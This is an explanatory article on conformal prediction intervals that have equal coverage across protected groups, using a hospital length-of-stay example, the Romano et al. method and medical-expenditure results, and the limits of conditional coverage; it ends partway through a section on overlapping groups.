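# Prediction intervals with equal coverage across groups as a way to report the uncertainty of AI recommendations

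## Prediction intervals, coverage and calibration

A prediction interval is a range of numbers meant to contain the unknown outcome of one new case. Suppose an AI model forecasts that a patient just admitted to intensive care will need 10 days there. A hospital manager, the decision maker, receives this forecast and chooses whether to keep the bed reserved or promise it to a surgical patient from day 12. Beside the forecast, the system could show a range, say 5 to 15 days. Since 2019, some statisticians have proposed ranges built to contain the true outcome equally often in every protected group, as a fair way to show decision makers how far to trust such a forecast.

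A forecast that a patient will stay 10 days is not enough for a hospital manager to decide when to promise the bed to the next patient. The manager can promise it for day 12 with little worry if the model is usually off by a day, but that promise is reckless if the model is usually off by a week. Swiss hospitals faced this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when beds were short and severe cases often stayed for a long time. *Probabilistic analysis of COVID-19 patients’ individual length of stay* describes a forecasting method for their intensive care units that uses what staff know within 24 hours of admission, including age, gender and a standard severity score. For each patient, the method gives a probability distribution over possible stays, from which a planner can read off an interval.

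Many common formulas for such intervals assume that the data have a particular shape, most often the bell curve. Lengths of stay do not follow a bell curve, because nobody stays for less than zero days and a few patients stay for months. A "distribution-free" method makes no assumption about the shape. The method explained below also does not assume that the model is accurate, and its guarantee holds for small samples as well as large ones, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Its one assumption is about how the new case relates to the old ones.

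### Coverage and calibrated probability

Coverage is the share of cases whose true outcome falls inside the interval. The user of the method picks a target, such as 90 percent, which sets the miss rate α at 0.1. If a hospital issues 90 percent intervals for the length of stay of 100 patients, about 90 of the actual stays should fall inside their intervals.

When the outcome is a category rather than a number, the equivalent of a prediction interval is a prediction set, a list of labels meant to contain the true one. A model that forecasts where a patient will go after discharge might return "home or rehabilitation clinic" for one patient and only "home" for another. The clinical review *Uncertainties in outcome modelling in radiation oncology* also distinguishes sets for categories from intervals for numbers, and it interprets a larger set or a wider interval as a sign of more uncertainty.

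A stated probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens among the cases given that probability. For example, if a model gives each of 100 patients a 20 percent probability of staying longer than 14 days, and about 20 of them do, the 20 percent figure is calibrated. Coverage does not apply to this example because the model gives a probability rather than a range.

Coverage and calibration are easy to confuse, partly because the vocabulary overlaps. For example, *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques* reports intervals for the number of patients reaching an emergency department each hour. The 90 percent intervals contained 91.4 percent of the outcomes and were 15.5 patients wide on average; the 95 percent intervals contained 94.0 percent and were 17.8 patients wide. The paper describes both as "well-calibrated",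 meaning that their coverage was close to the target. Under the narrower definition of calibration used here, those figures are evidence only about coverage.

Neither calibration nor coverage makes a forecast useful by itself. A model that gives every patient the hospital-wide frequency of long stays is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one patient from another. An interval from zero days to infinity has perfect coverage. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a prediction set containing every possible label always contains the true one. Coverage is useful only when the intervals are also reasonably narrow.

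### An interval for one patient and an interval for an average

Confidence intervals usually concern an average. Suppose 400 past patients stayed 10 days on average, with a standard deviation of 6 days. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the average is 10 ± 1.96 × 6/√400, or roughly 9.4 to 10.6 days. That range is useful for planning the hospital's budget but poor for predicting how long the next patient will need a bed, because most patients will stay less than 9.4 days or more than 10.6. With 40,000 past patients, the confidence interval would shrink to a few hours, while the next patient's stay would be as variable as before. A prediction interval has to be wide enough for that variation.

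Averages are usually easier to estimate than individual outcomes, but there is an exception. Suppose the hospital wants an interval for the average stay of patients with exactly this patient's features, guaranteed without assumptions about the data. If the features vary continuously, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any such interval must also contain the individual patient's own outcome at the guaranteed rate, so it must also be a valid prediction interval. Because no two patients share exactly the same features, the hospital cannot tell from the data whether the average is smooth, with individual stays varying around it, or jagged, passing through every observed stay. Statisticians usually avoid this problem by assuming that the average changes smoothly from one kind of patient to the next, but a distribution-free method does not make that assumption.

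### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors on held-out cases to turn any model's outputs into intervals or sets with guaranteed average coverage. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed it between 1996 and 1999, according to the history in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022). The original version refits the model for every candidate outcome, which takes a lot of computation. In 2002 Vovk, Gammerman, Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou introduced the split version, which fits the model once and is now the most widely used. Glenn Shafer came up with the name in 2003, while he and Vovk were writing the first book on the subject.

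For a numerical forecast the split version has four steps.

1. Divide the past cases with known outcomes into two parts, and fit the model on the first part only.
2. Run the fitted model on the n cases in the second part, the calibration data. For each case record the error: the distance between the forecast and the actual outcome, ignoring the sign.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest. Compute the rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up to a whole number", and take the k-th smallest error. Call it q.
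4. For a new case, report the forecast minus q to the forecast plus q.

Here is the procedure with invented numbers. A hospital holds back nine former patients, and the model's errors on them are 2, 0.5, 4, 1, 9, 1.5, 3, 5 and 2.5 days. The manager accepts a miss rate of α = 0.2, so the target coverage is 80 percent. The rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. In sorted order the errors are

0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, **5**, 9

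and the eighth is 5 days. The new patient's forecast is 10 days, so the interval runs from 5 to 15 days. Day 12 lies well inside it, and a manager who promises the bed for that day is taking a real chance.

Higher coverage requires a wider interval. At α = 0.1 the rank is 9, q is 9 days, and the interval runs from 1 to 19 days. At α = 0.05 the rank is 10, but there are only nine errors. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) adds one infinitely large error to the list in its version of the proof, which makes the tenth error and the interval infinite. An infinite interval is useless to the manager but correct, because nine cases are too few to guarantee 95 percent coverage without further assumptions. The smallest number of calibration cases that gives a finite interval is 9 for 90 percent coverage, 19 for 95 percent and 99 for 99 percent.

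The same method makes prediction sets. Only the measure of error changes, because labels cannot be subtracted from one another. In Angelopoulos and Bates's image-recognition example, the error on a held-out picture is one minus the score the model gave the true label. The set for a new picture contains every label whose error would be no larger than q. The model's scores need not be calibrated probabilities for this to work.

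### Why the rank gives the coverage

The argument uses only counting, with no formula for the distribution of errors. Adding the new patient to the nine held-out ones gives ten patients and ten errors. The new patient's error is unknown, but it must have a rank from 1 (smallest) to 10 (largest). We assume for simplicity that no two errors are equal. If the ten patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about their errors, the new patient's error has a 1/10 probability of holding each rank.

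The interval contains the new patient's actual stay exactly when the new error is no larger than q, the eighth smallest of the nine old errors. The new error must therefore rank from first to eighth smallest among the ten. The interval misses the stay at the other two ranks, where the new error is between 5 and 9 days or above 9. The probability of coverage is therefore 8/10.

In general the new error holds one of n + 1 equally likely ranks, and the first k of them lead to coverage. So the probability is

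k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

Rounding up never lowers coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1). Ties can raise coverage beyond that bound but never bring it below the target.

The argument also explains the "+1" in the formula, which looks arbitrary. With ten held-out patients and a target of 80 percent, the formula picks the ninth-smallest error because the new patient counts as an eleventh. This gives coverage of 9/11, or about 82 percent, whereas the eighth-smallest error would give only 8/11, or about 73 percent.

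The argument assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. This assumption is needed only to show that every rank is equally likely. The rest of the argument is arithmetic that holds for any list of numbers. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but cases can be exchangeable without being independent. For example, ten patient files drawn at random from one drawer without replacement are exchangeable, even though each draw affects which files are left. If new patients differ systematically from the calibration patients, the ranks are no longer equally likely and the guarantee no longer holds.

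This is also why step 1 uses held-out patients. A model usually fits the cases it was trained on better than new ones. If the hospital measured errors on the training patients, those errors would tend to be too small, and the new patient's error would rank near the top too often. With the fitted model fixed, if the held-out patients and the new patient are exchangeable, so are their errors, whatever the model is. A crude model that forecasts 10 days for everybody would also reach 80 percent coverage, but its errors would probably be larger, so the manager would get a wider interval.

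### What the probability refers to

The 80 percent is an average over all the randomness in the exercise, including which nine patients ended up in the calibration data. Statisticians call this marginal coverage, meaning coverage averaged over the whole population. The long-run coverage for one particular q can differ from 80 percent. If a hospital happened to hold back nine easy cases, it would get a small q, and its intervals would miss too often for as long as it used that q.

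Long-run coverage varies from one calibration to another. For independent cases without ties, it exactly follows a Beta distribution that depends only on n and α. With nine cases and α = 0.2, the average is 80 percent and the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points, so long-run coverage of 68 percent would not be unusual. The worked example is therefore useful for following the arithmetic, but nine errors are too few for a hospital to manage its beds with. With 1,000 cases and a 90 percent target, Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical range at 88 to 92 percent, and they suggest about 1,000 calibration cases as a rule of thumb.

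### Intervals that vary from case to case

The simple recipe gives every patient an interval of the same width, plus or minus 5 days. This is often a poor fit because some patients are much harder to forecast than others. To fix this, we can change how step 2 measures error and still rank the errors the same way.

The hospital can train a second model, also on the first part of the data, to estimate the likely size of the error for each patient. It then divides each held-out error by that estimate before sorting. If the chosen ratio is 1.5, a patient with a forecast of 10 days and a likely error of 2 days gets an interval of 10 ± 3 days. With a likely error of 6 days, the interval would be 10 ± 9 days.

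A second option, conformalized quantile regression, starts from a model that forecasts a low and a high value for each patient, say 6 and 17 days. The error is now the distance from the actual stay to the nearer end of that range, counted as negative if the stay falls inside it. If q is 1 day, the interval widens to 5 to 18 days; if q is minus 1, it shrinks to 7 to 16. The interval need not be symmetric, which suits lengths of stay because they run far over the forecast more often than they fall equally far short of it.

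The coverage guarantee is the same for all of these, because the rank argument doesn't depend on how the errors were measured. But Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of error measure the most important decision in practice, since a bad one produces intervals too wide to use. The rank argument also holds for any patient population, as long as the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, so a hospital can run the whole procedure separately on each group's calibration data.

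## The proposal: intervals with equal coverage in every protected group

Prediction intervals can have 90 percent coverage over a whole population and still nearly always miss the outcome for one group. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the extreme case, in which group A makes up 90 percent of the population and group B the other 10 percent. If every interval for A contains the outcome and no interval for B does, overall coverage is exactly 90 percent, and a hospital that checks only the overall figure will find nothing wrong.

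Romano, Barber, Sabatti and Candès (2019) proposed a stricter standard in *With Malice Towards None*, requiring coverage to reach the target within every protected group, such as those defined by race, sex, age or disability in US discrimination law. Their March 2020 revision argues the case more fully, and the final version, *With Malice Toward None*, appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* that April. Their main example is a college admissions office that receives a forecast of each applicant's grade average after two years of study. The office would also see a range that contains the student's actual average 90 percent of the time, whichever group the student belongs to.

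*Beyond Procedure* (2026) traces group-by-group calibration, which statisticians call "Mondrian" conformal prediction, to a 2003 paper by Vovk and colleagues. Romano and colleagues later combined it with quantile regression and argued that fairness requires it.

### The definition

Let X be a person's features, A the person's group, Y the outcome and C(X, A) the interval. Equal coverage at miss rate α means that

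P(Y ∈ C(X, A) | A = a) ≥ 1 − α for every group a.

The vertical bar means "given that". As with marginal coverage, the probability is an average over the past cases and the new one, but here the new case always comes from group a.

The formula only sets a minimum coverage, so intervals with 90 percent coverage in one group and 99 percent in another would satisfy it. The coverages are nearly equal because the method also has an upper bound on coverage, given below.

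### A worked example with two groups

Suppose the hospital's patients belong to groups A and B. The hospital uses one model for everybody and has set aside the records of 99 former patients from A and 19 from B. For each of these patients, it records the model's error in days, ignoring the sign. It wants 90 percent coverage.

If the hospital pools the errors, it has 118 of them and the rank is ⌈119 × 0.9⌉ = 108. Suppose the 108th smallest error is 5 days. Every new patient then gets an interval of the forecast plus or minus 5 days. That interval would have contained the actual stay of 94 of the 99 patients in A (95%) but only 14 of the 19 in B (74%).

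If the hospital calibrates each group separately, the rank is ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90 in A and ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18 in B. Suppose A's 90th error is 4 days and B's 18th is 9 days. A patient in A and a patient in B with the same forecast of 10 days then get different intervals.

| Calibration | Group | Error used | Calibration cases covered | Interval for a forecast of 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | A | 5 days | 94 of 99 (95%) | 5 to 15 days |
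| Pooled | B | 5 days | 14 of 19 (74%) | 5 to 15 days |
| Separate | A | 4 days | 90 of 99 (91%) | 6 to 14 days |
| Separate | B | 9 days | 18 of 19 (95%) | 1 to 19 days |

With separate calibration, a new patient in either group has a 90 percent probability of coverage. In B, for example, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any of 20 ranks, and the interval covers the outcome if the error has one of the first 18.

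The rank argument still works because sorting people into groups does not destroy exchangeability. Suppose the 118 old patients and the new one are exchangeable, and the new one belongs to B. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the 19 old B patients and the new one are then exchangeable with each other. This holds because swapping two B patients changes neither the joint distribution of the whole list nor which places in it belong to B. But the hospital must choose the groups without looking at the calibration data. If it drew the boundary around the patients with the largest errors, the ranks would no longer be equally likely.

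B's interval is less dependable than A's because B has fewer cases. Its width depends on B's second-largest error, so one or two unusual patients can change it a lot. If cases are independent and there are no ties, long-run coverage follows a Beta distribution, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points in A and 6.5 in B. The chance that long-run coverage is below 80 percent is therefore about 8 percent in B and under 1 percent in A. *Beyond Procedure* points out that splitting calibration data leaves each group with fewer cases and more variable coverage.

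Mondrian calibration also does not allow groups to overlap. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) points out this limitation and proposes a method that allows overlap. A hospital using Mondrian calibration that wants 90 percent coverage both for women and for patients over 65 would have to calibrate each combination of sex and age separately. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. Each needs at least nine calibration cases for a finite interval, and far more for a stable one.

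### The algorithm

The worked example adds the same number of days to every forecast in a group. Romano and colleagues start from conformalized quantile regression instead, so the interval's width also varies from person to person within the group.

Quantile regression trains a model to forecast a chosen percentile of the outcome, rather than its average, by penalizing overestimates and underestimates unequally. For the 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 for each day the actual stay exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each day it falls short. Because underestimates are penalized 19 times as heavily per day, the average penalty is lowest when the forecast is a length of stay that 95 percent of similar patients do not exceed.

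The algorithm has five steps.

1. Split the past cases at random into a training part and a calibration part.
2. On the training part, fit a lower function q_lo and an upper function q_hi. For α = 0.1 they can estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome for a person with given features.
3. For each calibration case i in the new person's group, compute the score E_i = max{q_lo(X_i) − Y_i, Y_i − q_hi(X_i)}. The score is positive outside the fitted range and negative inside it.
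4. Sort the group's scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n_a + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and n_a is the number of calibration cases in group a. Call it Q_a.
5. Report the interval from q_lo(x) − Q_a to q_hi(x) + Q_a, where x stands for the new person's features.

If the fitted range is 6 to 17 days, a calibration patient who stayed 20 days has a score of 3, one who stayed 4 days has a score of 2, and one who stayed 15 days has a score of −2. As before, a positive threshold widens the range and a negative one narrows it, but now each group has its own threshold. If a single forecast replaces both functions, the score is the size of the error, and the algorithm is the one in the worked example.

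Theorem 1 of the paper gives the guarantee. If the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, then for every group a

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X, A) | A = a) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n_a + 1).

These are the bounds for marginal coverage, with the group's number of calibration cases in place of the total. The upper bound again requires that no two scores are equal. With 99 calibration cases in A and 19 in B, coverage is between 90 and 91 percent in A and between 90 and 95 percent in B. With 1,000 cases in each group, the two coverages could differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.

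Lemma 1, on which the theorem rests, contains a misprint. In both the 2019 preprint and the 2020 revision, its two bounds have α where they should have 1 − α. As printed, the lemma would guarantee only 10 percent coverage for a 90 percent interval. The proof of the theorem uses the correct bounds, so the misprint does not affect the result. The error probably comes from *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019), an earlier paper by Romano, Evan Patterson and Candès. In the matching lemma there, α is the level of the quantile itself, so a bound of α is correct.

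### Joint and groupwise training

In step 2, the analyst can fit the two functions on everyone's data (what Romano and colleagues call joint training) or only on data from the new person's group (groupwise training). The theorem covers both because the calibration in steps 3 to 5 uses only data from that group.

The choice affects how wide the intervals are. Joint training uses more data, and what a model learns about age and length of stay in A may improve its forecasts in B. Groupwise training can do better if the features relate to the outcome differently in the two groups, provided each group is large enough to learn from. Romano and colleagues prefer joint training partly for fairness, since everyone's forecast then comes from the same model and only the final adjustment depends on the group. Both versions require knowing which group each person belongs to, and decision makers are not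 always legally allowed to use that information.

### The medical-expenditure study

Romano and colleagues tested their numerical intervals on the 2016 Medical Expenditure Panel Survey from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. After dropping incomplete records, they had data on 15,656 people, 9,640 non-white and 6,016 white. They used 139 features, including age, race, poverty status, health, and type of insurance, to predict a score for how much medical care each person used.

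Romano's code page, *Reliable Predictive Inference*, credits the method of preparing the data to AIF 360, IBM's toolkit for detecting bias. According to the AIF 360 tutorial, the score is the sum of office visits, outpatient visits, emergency visits, nights in hospital and home health visits. The average is roughly 10, but only about 17 percent of people reach 10, because a few people use a great deal of care. Because the scores are so skewed, Romano and colleagues forecast log(1 + score) instead of the score. "White" means white and not Hispanic, and "non-white" means everyone else.

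Romano and colleagues first compared the errors of a neural network's plain forecasts. Actual use was at or below the forecast for 51 percent of non-white people and 45 percent of white people, so the forecasts were relatively high for non-white people. The middle 90 percent of the errors (actual minus forecast) ran from −1.04 to 1.59 for non-white people and from −1.25 to 1.83 for white people. The researchers read the higher upper figure for white people as more evidence that the forecasts were too high for non-white people. But white people's errors extended further in both directions, which a simple shift in the forecasts would not explain, so these figures are better evidence that white people's use of care was harder to forecast.

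The main experiment compared six ways of making 90 percent intervals, with the two ends set separately so that about 5 percent of outcomes would fall beyond each. Romano and colleagues repeated it on 40 random splits of the data. Each split used 20 percent of the people for testing and divided the rest equally between training and calibration. Interval widths are on the log scale.

| Starting point | Calibration | Training | Coverage: non-white | Coverage: white | Width: non-white | Width: white |
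|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | Pooled | Joint | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Single forecast | By group | Joint | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Single forecast | By group | Groupwise | 90.3% | 90.1% | 2.76 | 3.18 |
| Quantile functions | Pooled | Joint | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| Quantile functions | By group | Joint | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |
| Quantile functions | By group | Groupwise | 90.4% | 90.0% | 2.57 | 3.20 |

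The pooled intervals around a single forecast show the problem that Romano and colleagues aimed to solve. They covered about 90 percent of people overall, but missed the true value for 12.9 percent of white people and only 8.0 percent of non-white people. Calibrating each group separately brought coverage to about 90 percent in both by widening the intervals for white people and narrowing them for non-white people. In every comparison, training one model on both groups gave slightly narrower intervals than training a separate model for each group.

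With quantile functions, however, the pooled intervals already had nearly equal coverage, at 90.5 and 89.4 percent. The 2019 preprint said that they attained equal coverage without being designed for it, and the 2020 revision qualified this with "almost". Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that if the scores have similar distributions in each group, the groups' separate thresholds will be close to the pooled one. Here the quantile functions had already given white people wider ranges, so separate calibration had little left to correct and changed the average widths by 0.02 or less. Its main benefit was the guarantee, which would matter more with a model that captured the differences between groups less well.

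The widths are on a log scale. For non-white people, the average width of 2.53 means that one plus the upper end of the interval is about 12.5 times one plus the lower end. For white people, the average width is 3.10 and the ratio is about 22. An interval of average width that starts at zero would end at a score of about 11.5 for a non-white person and 21 for a white person. The AIF 360 tutorial counts a score of 10 or more as high use. Both intervals range from no use to high use, so the forecasts are not very informative for either group.

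Both groups in this study were also large, with roughly 3,900 non-white and 2,400 white calibration cases in each split. The study is therefore a poor test of how the method works for a small minority, whose coverage varies much more from one calibration to another.

Later work on numerical intervals finds the same pattern. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) forecasts how brain measurements change over time and puts a band around each forecast. Pooled calibration made the bands too narrow for several groups, including Black and Asian participants and patients with mild cognitive impairment. Calibrating each group separately widened those bands enough to reach the target coverage. *pintervals* (2026), which describes an R package, reports simulations with four US regions. Several kinds of interval had about the right coverage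 overall, but methods that took account of the regions came much closer to the target within each one.

The groups can consist of things other than people. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) applies the algorithm to road segments grouped by how sharply they curve, and reports coverage of 90.5 and 90.8 percent in the two groups. Since the theorem holds even for road segments, where fairness is not at issue, showing that equal coverage is fair requires a separate argument.

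### The argument for equal coverage

Most earlier definitions of fairness in machine learning compare decisions or errors across groups. One requires that people who deserve an opportunity, such as parole, are equally likely to be refused it in every group. Romano and colleagues list several problems with such definitions. It is often unclear how to satisfy them with limited data. Some provably conflict with one another, and the right one depends on the situation. Enforcing them can also hurt the groups they are meant to protect.

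Their example of a conflict with accuracy is Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder about 100 times more common in infants of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry than in other infants. An accurate model would be expected to detect a smaller share of the cases among the other infants because the disease is so rare in that group. Equalizing the two detection rates would make the predictions worse for at least one group. Equal coverage avoids this problem because it changes only the range around a forecast.

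The positive case for equal coverage rests on five premises. The numbering here is not in the paper.

1. *Advice from an algorithm should come with a measure of its uncertainty.* Romano and colleagues write that "No algorithm should be ever deployed without a precise and intelligible description" of its errors and its statistical guarantees. As an argument about decisions, this requires that knowing the uncertainty can change what somebody does for the better. A hospital manager who has to promise the bed for day 12 whatever the forecast gains nothing from a range. A manager who can keep a spare bed, or wait two days before promising anything, might gain a lot.

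2. *People understand intervals easily.* Romano and colleagues call intervals an intuitive measure of the limits of a forecast, but their study measured only coverage and width and did not involve any readers. A manager who sees "6 to 14 days, 90 percent" has to understand that the method succeeds for about 90 percent of patients in the group. The manager also has to avoid treating day 14 as a firm limit, or every day in the range as equally likely. Even a manager who understands all this may not know what to do about the bed.

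3. *Equal coverage is unbiased treatment.* "Unbiased" has a narrow meaning here: the stated 90 percent is equally true for each group. A model that overestimates every stay in B by a week can still have 90 percent coverage in B if the intervals are wide enough. For equal coverage to amount to fair treatment, a miss should do about as much harm in one group as in another. The chosen groups must also be the ones that matter. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression*, object that equal coverage for broad groups does not guarantee it for finer ones, such as women with low incomes, once people with the same true outcome are compared.

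For equal coverage to be the right standard, coverage must also be the most important guarantee in the situation, as Romano and colleagues accept. They distinguish properties that a method must have from those that are desirable, much as statisticians require a limit on false positives in a hypothesis test and then look for the test with the fewest false negatives. For forecasts of students' grades, they require equal coverage and treat equal width as desirable. For parole, they suggest that the requirement might instead be a limit, in every group, on the probability of denying freedom to somebody who deserves it.

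4. *Unequal widths reveal unequal knowledge and prompt people to collect better data.* Romano and colleagues give the example of genetic risk scores, which are less accurate for people without European ancestry because most of the underlying studies recruited Europeans. Wider intervals for everyone else would make that visible. But intervals can be wider for other reasons, as the authors acknowledge. The analyst may have picked features that suit one group better, or the outcome may simply vary more in one group, in which case more data might not help. The medical-expenditure study does not settle which explanation applies to its own result. White people had wider intervals, and there were also fewer of them in the data. Training on equal numbers from each group would have been a simple way to check whether sample size was the cause.

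The premise also requires somebody to see the widths for both groups and have the money and authority to act on them. A doctor who looks at one patient's interval can't see how the widths differ between groups or why. The 2019 preprint by Romano and colleagues suggested that intervals with both equal coverage and equal width might be a landmark of truly fair treatment. Their 2020 revision dropped this suggestion and warned against assuming that a fair method must produce equal widths. Other researchers have since taken up that question.

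5. *Assessing risk should be kept apart from deciding policy.* Here Romano and colleagues follow Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who point out that a correct 20 percent estimate of the chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime does not determine whether a judge should release that defendant. On this view the statistician supplies honest intervals and the decision maker chooses what to do with them. This works only if the statistician's choices don't settle the policy in advance. Somebody has to choose the groups and the 90 percent target, and both affect the widths. Suppose the hospital manager promises each bed for the day after the interval ends. With a forecast of 10 days, the next patient could have the bed on day 15 if the current patient is in A, but only on day 20 if the current patient is in B. The manager never decided to treat the two groups differently, but the rule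 does so anyway.

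## What a 90 percent figure for a group says about a single case

Suppose a new patient in group B has a forecast of 10 days, and the hospital's screen shows "1 to 19 days, 90 percent". The manager could interpret that label in at least four ways, and group-by-group calibration does not support all of them.

| What the manager may take "90 percent" to mean | Does the guarantee support it? |
|---|---|
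| Over all patients, the method's intervals contain the actual stay 90 percent of the time on average | Yes |
| Over patients in B, they contain it 90 percent of the time on average | Yes, if the hospital calibrates B separately |
| The system now in use, with its threshold from 19 old cases, covers 90 percent of future patients in B | Only roughly, because 19 cases are few |
| This patient's stay has a 90 percent chance of being between 1 and 19 days | No |

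Equal coverage prevents a good overall average from hiding poor coverage in a protected group, but each group's figure is still an average over its members. If half of B's patients have diabetes, 90 percent coverage for B could mean 82 percent for them and 98 percent for the rest. For a diabetic patient in B, 90 and 82 percent would both be correct group averages, but neither would be the chance that this patient's interval contains the true outcome.

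### The coverage of one system in use

The long-run coverage of a system in use depends on which cases happened to be in its calibration data. For independent cases without ties, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, give the exact form of its Beta distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

and the brackets mean "round down".

The formula follows from the ranks of the calibration errors. Each error has a percentile, which is the share of all patients whose error is no larger. Whatever the distribution of the errors, these percentiles behave like random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The method picks the k-th smallest error, and the percentile of that error is the system's coverage. The k-th smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, and k equals n + 1 − l.

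In the running example l is 10 for A and 2 for B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration cases | 99 | 19 |
| Distribution of coverage | Beta(90, 10) | Beta(18, 2) |
| Mean | 90% | 90% |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 points | 6.5 points |
| Range holding the middle 90% of calibration samples | 85% to 94% | 77% to 98% |
| Chance that coverage is below 90% | 46% | 42% |

Although the theorem guarantees equal coverage, the coverage actually achieved is therefore less certain for B than for A. Both groups have a little under an even chance of ending up below the target, but B can end up much further below it. The difference between the two groups' coverages has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A hospital could easily have 93 percent coverage in A and 84 percent in B for as long as it uses these thresholds, without contradicting the theorem.

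More data reduces the variation in coverage, but slowly. At a 90 percent target, the standard deviation of coverage is about √(0.09/(n + 2)), where n is the number of cases, so halving it takes roughly four times as many cases.

A hospital can also ask for a stronger promise, namely that coverage will reach 90 percent with high probability over the choice of calibration sample. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate of the system in use is no higher than

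α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For δ = 0.1, this limits the miss rate to 21 percent in A and 35 percent in B. The formula is simple but loose, since the Beta distribution gives limits of about 14 and 19 percent at the same level of confidence.

To get 90 percent coverage with 90 percent confidence, the hospital must use a larger error. In A it would use the 94th smallest instead of the 90th. In B even the largest of the 19 errors leaves a 14 percent chance that coverage is below 90 percent, so B would need at least 22 cases. This stronger guarantee is still an average over new patients, as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes is true of most guarantees for a given calibration sample.

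### Why no method can promise 90 percent for each person

The promise that a patient would most like to have is conditional coverage, which holds for every individual combination of features:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

Even this would leave some averaging, because two patients with identical records can stay for different lengths of time. But it would rule out the problem with diabetic patients, since diabetes is one of the features.

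Building on a proof by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, Vovk showed that no useful method can guarantee its target coverage at every exact set of features x for every possible population. A method with that guarantee would produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every x that has zero probability of occurring exactly. Vovk's result also covers prediction sets, which at those x must include each possible label with at least the target probability. With ten possible diagnoses and a 90 percent target, the average set would contain at least nine of them.

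The proof compares two populations that the hospital cannot tell apart. Suppose the features include a finely measured blood value, so that no past patient has exactly the new patient's record, and the method usually gives this patient a finite interval, such as 1 to 19 days. Suppose a second population is identical to the first, except that the one patient in a million who closely resembles this one always stays for 300 days. A sample of 118 past patients would include none of them 99.99 percent of the time, so the method would almost always get the same data and return the same interval. But if the method guarantees 90 percent coverage for each individual patient, the guarantee must also hold in the second population, so the interval must contain 300 with about 90 percent probability. The same argument works for 301 days, 3,000 days or any other number, so the interval's average length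 must be infinite.

A method can give every patient exactly 90 percent coverage without telling them anything useful. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes one that ignores the data and returns the whole number line with probability 0.9 and an empty set otherwise.

The result has three conditions, and relaxing any of them makes some form of conditional coverage possible. The first is that exact feature combinations do not recur. If the hospital records only sex and four age bands, there are eight kinds of patient, and with enough data it can calibrate each kind separately. The second is that nothing is assumed about the population. If stays change smoothly with the features, a method can use data from similar patients and approach conditional coverage as the data grow. But the hospital then has to trust that assumption,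 because it cannot check it for an individual patient.

The third condition is that the promise applies to single individuals. Barber and colleagues tried relaxing it by requiring 90 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however the group is defined. If δ is 10 percent, a crude way to achieve this is to give everyone a 99 percent interval. At most 1 percent of all patients are then missed, so even if all the misses fall in one group that makes up 10 percent of patients, that group's miss rate is at most 10 percent. With the hospital's 118 pooled errors, this means using the largest error, which is at least 9 days, so every patient in A would get an interval at least as wide as those in B.

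Barber and colleagues proved that, when no exact feature combination has positive probability, no method can produce narrower intervals on average than this crude approach or a randomized variant of it. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) similarly describes the result as showing that coverage in all large groups is possible only as a trivial consequence of ordinary coverage.

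The remaining option is to promise coverage for a limited list of groups. The list can even be infinite, provided it is not too flexible for the amount of data. For example, a hospital might want 90 percent coverage in every group of all patients within some distance of a given patient. Barber and colleagues show that with 100 past cases and 201 or more continuous features, this list is so flexible that the hospital again does no better than the crude approach. With few features and many cases, useful intervals are possible. Equal coverage for protected groups is the simplest version of this compromise, and its weakness is that somebody has to choose the list.

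### Gaps where groups overlap

Checking each protected attribute separately can miss a problem. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, illustrate this with a classifier that treats white women and Black men badly. Suppose its prediction sets have 80 percent coverage for those two groups and 100 percent for white men and Black women, and all four groups are the same size. Coverage is then 90 percent for women, for men, for white people and for Black people.

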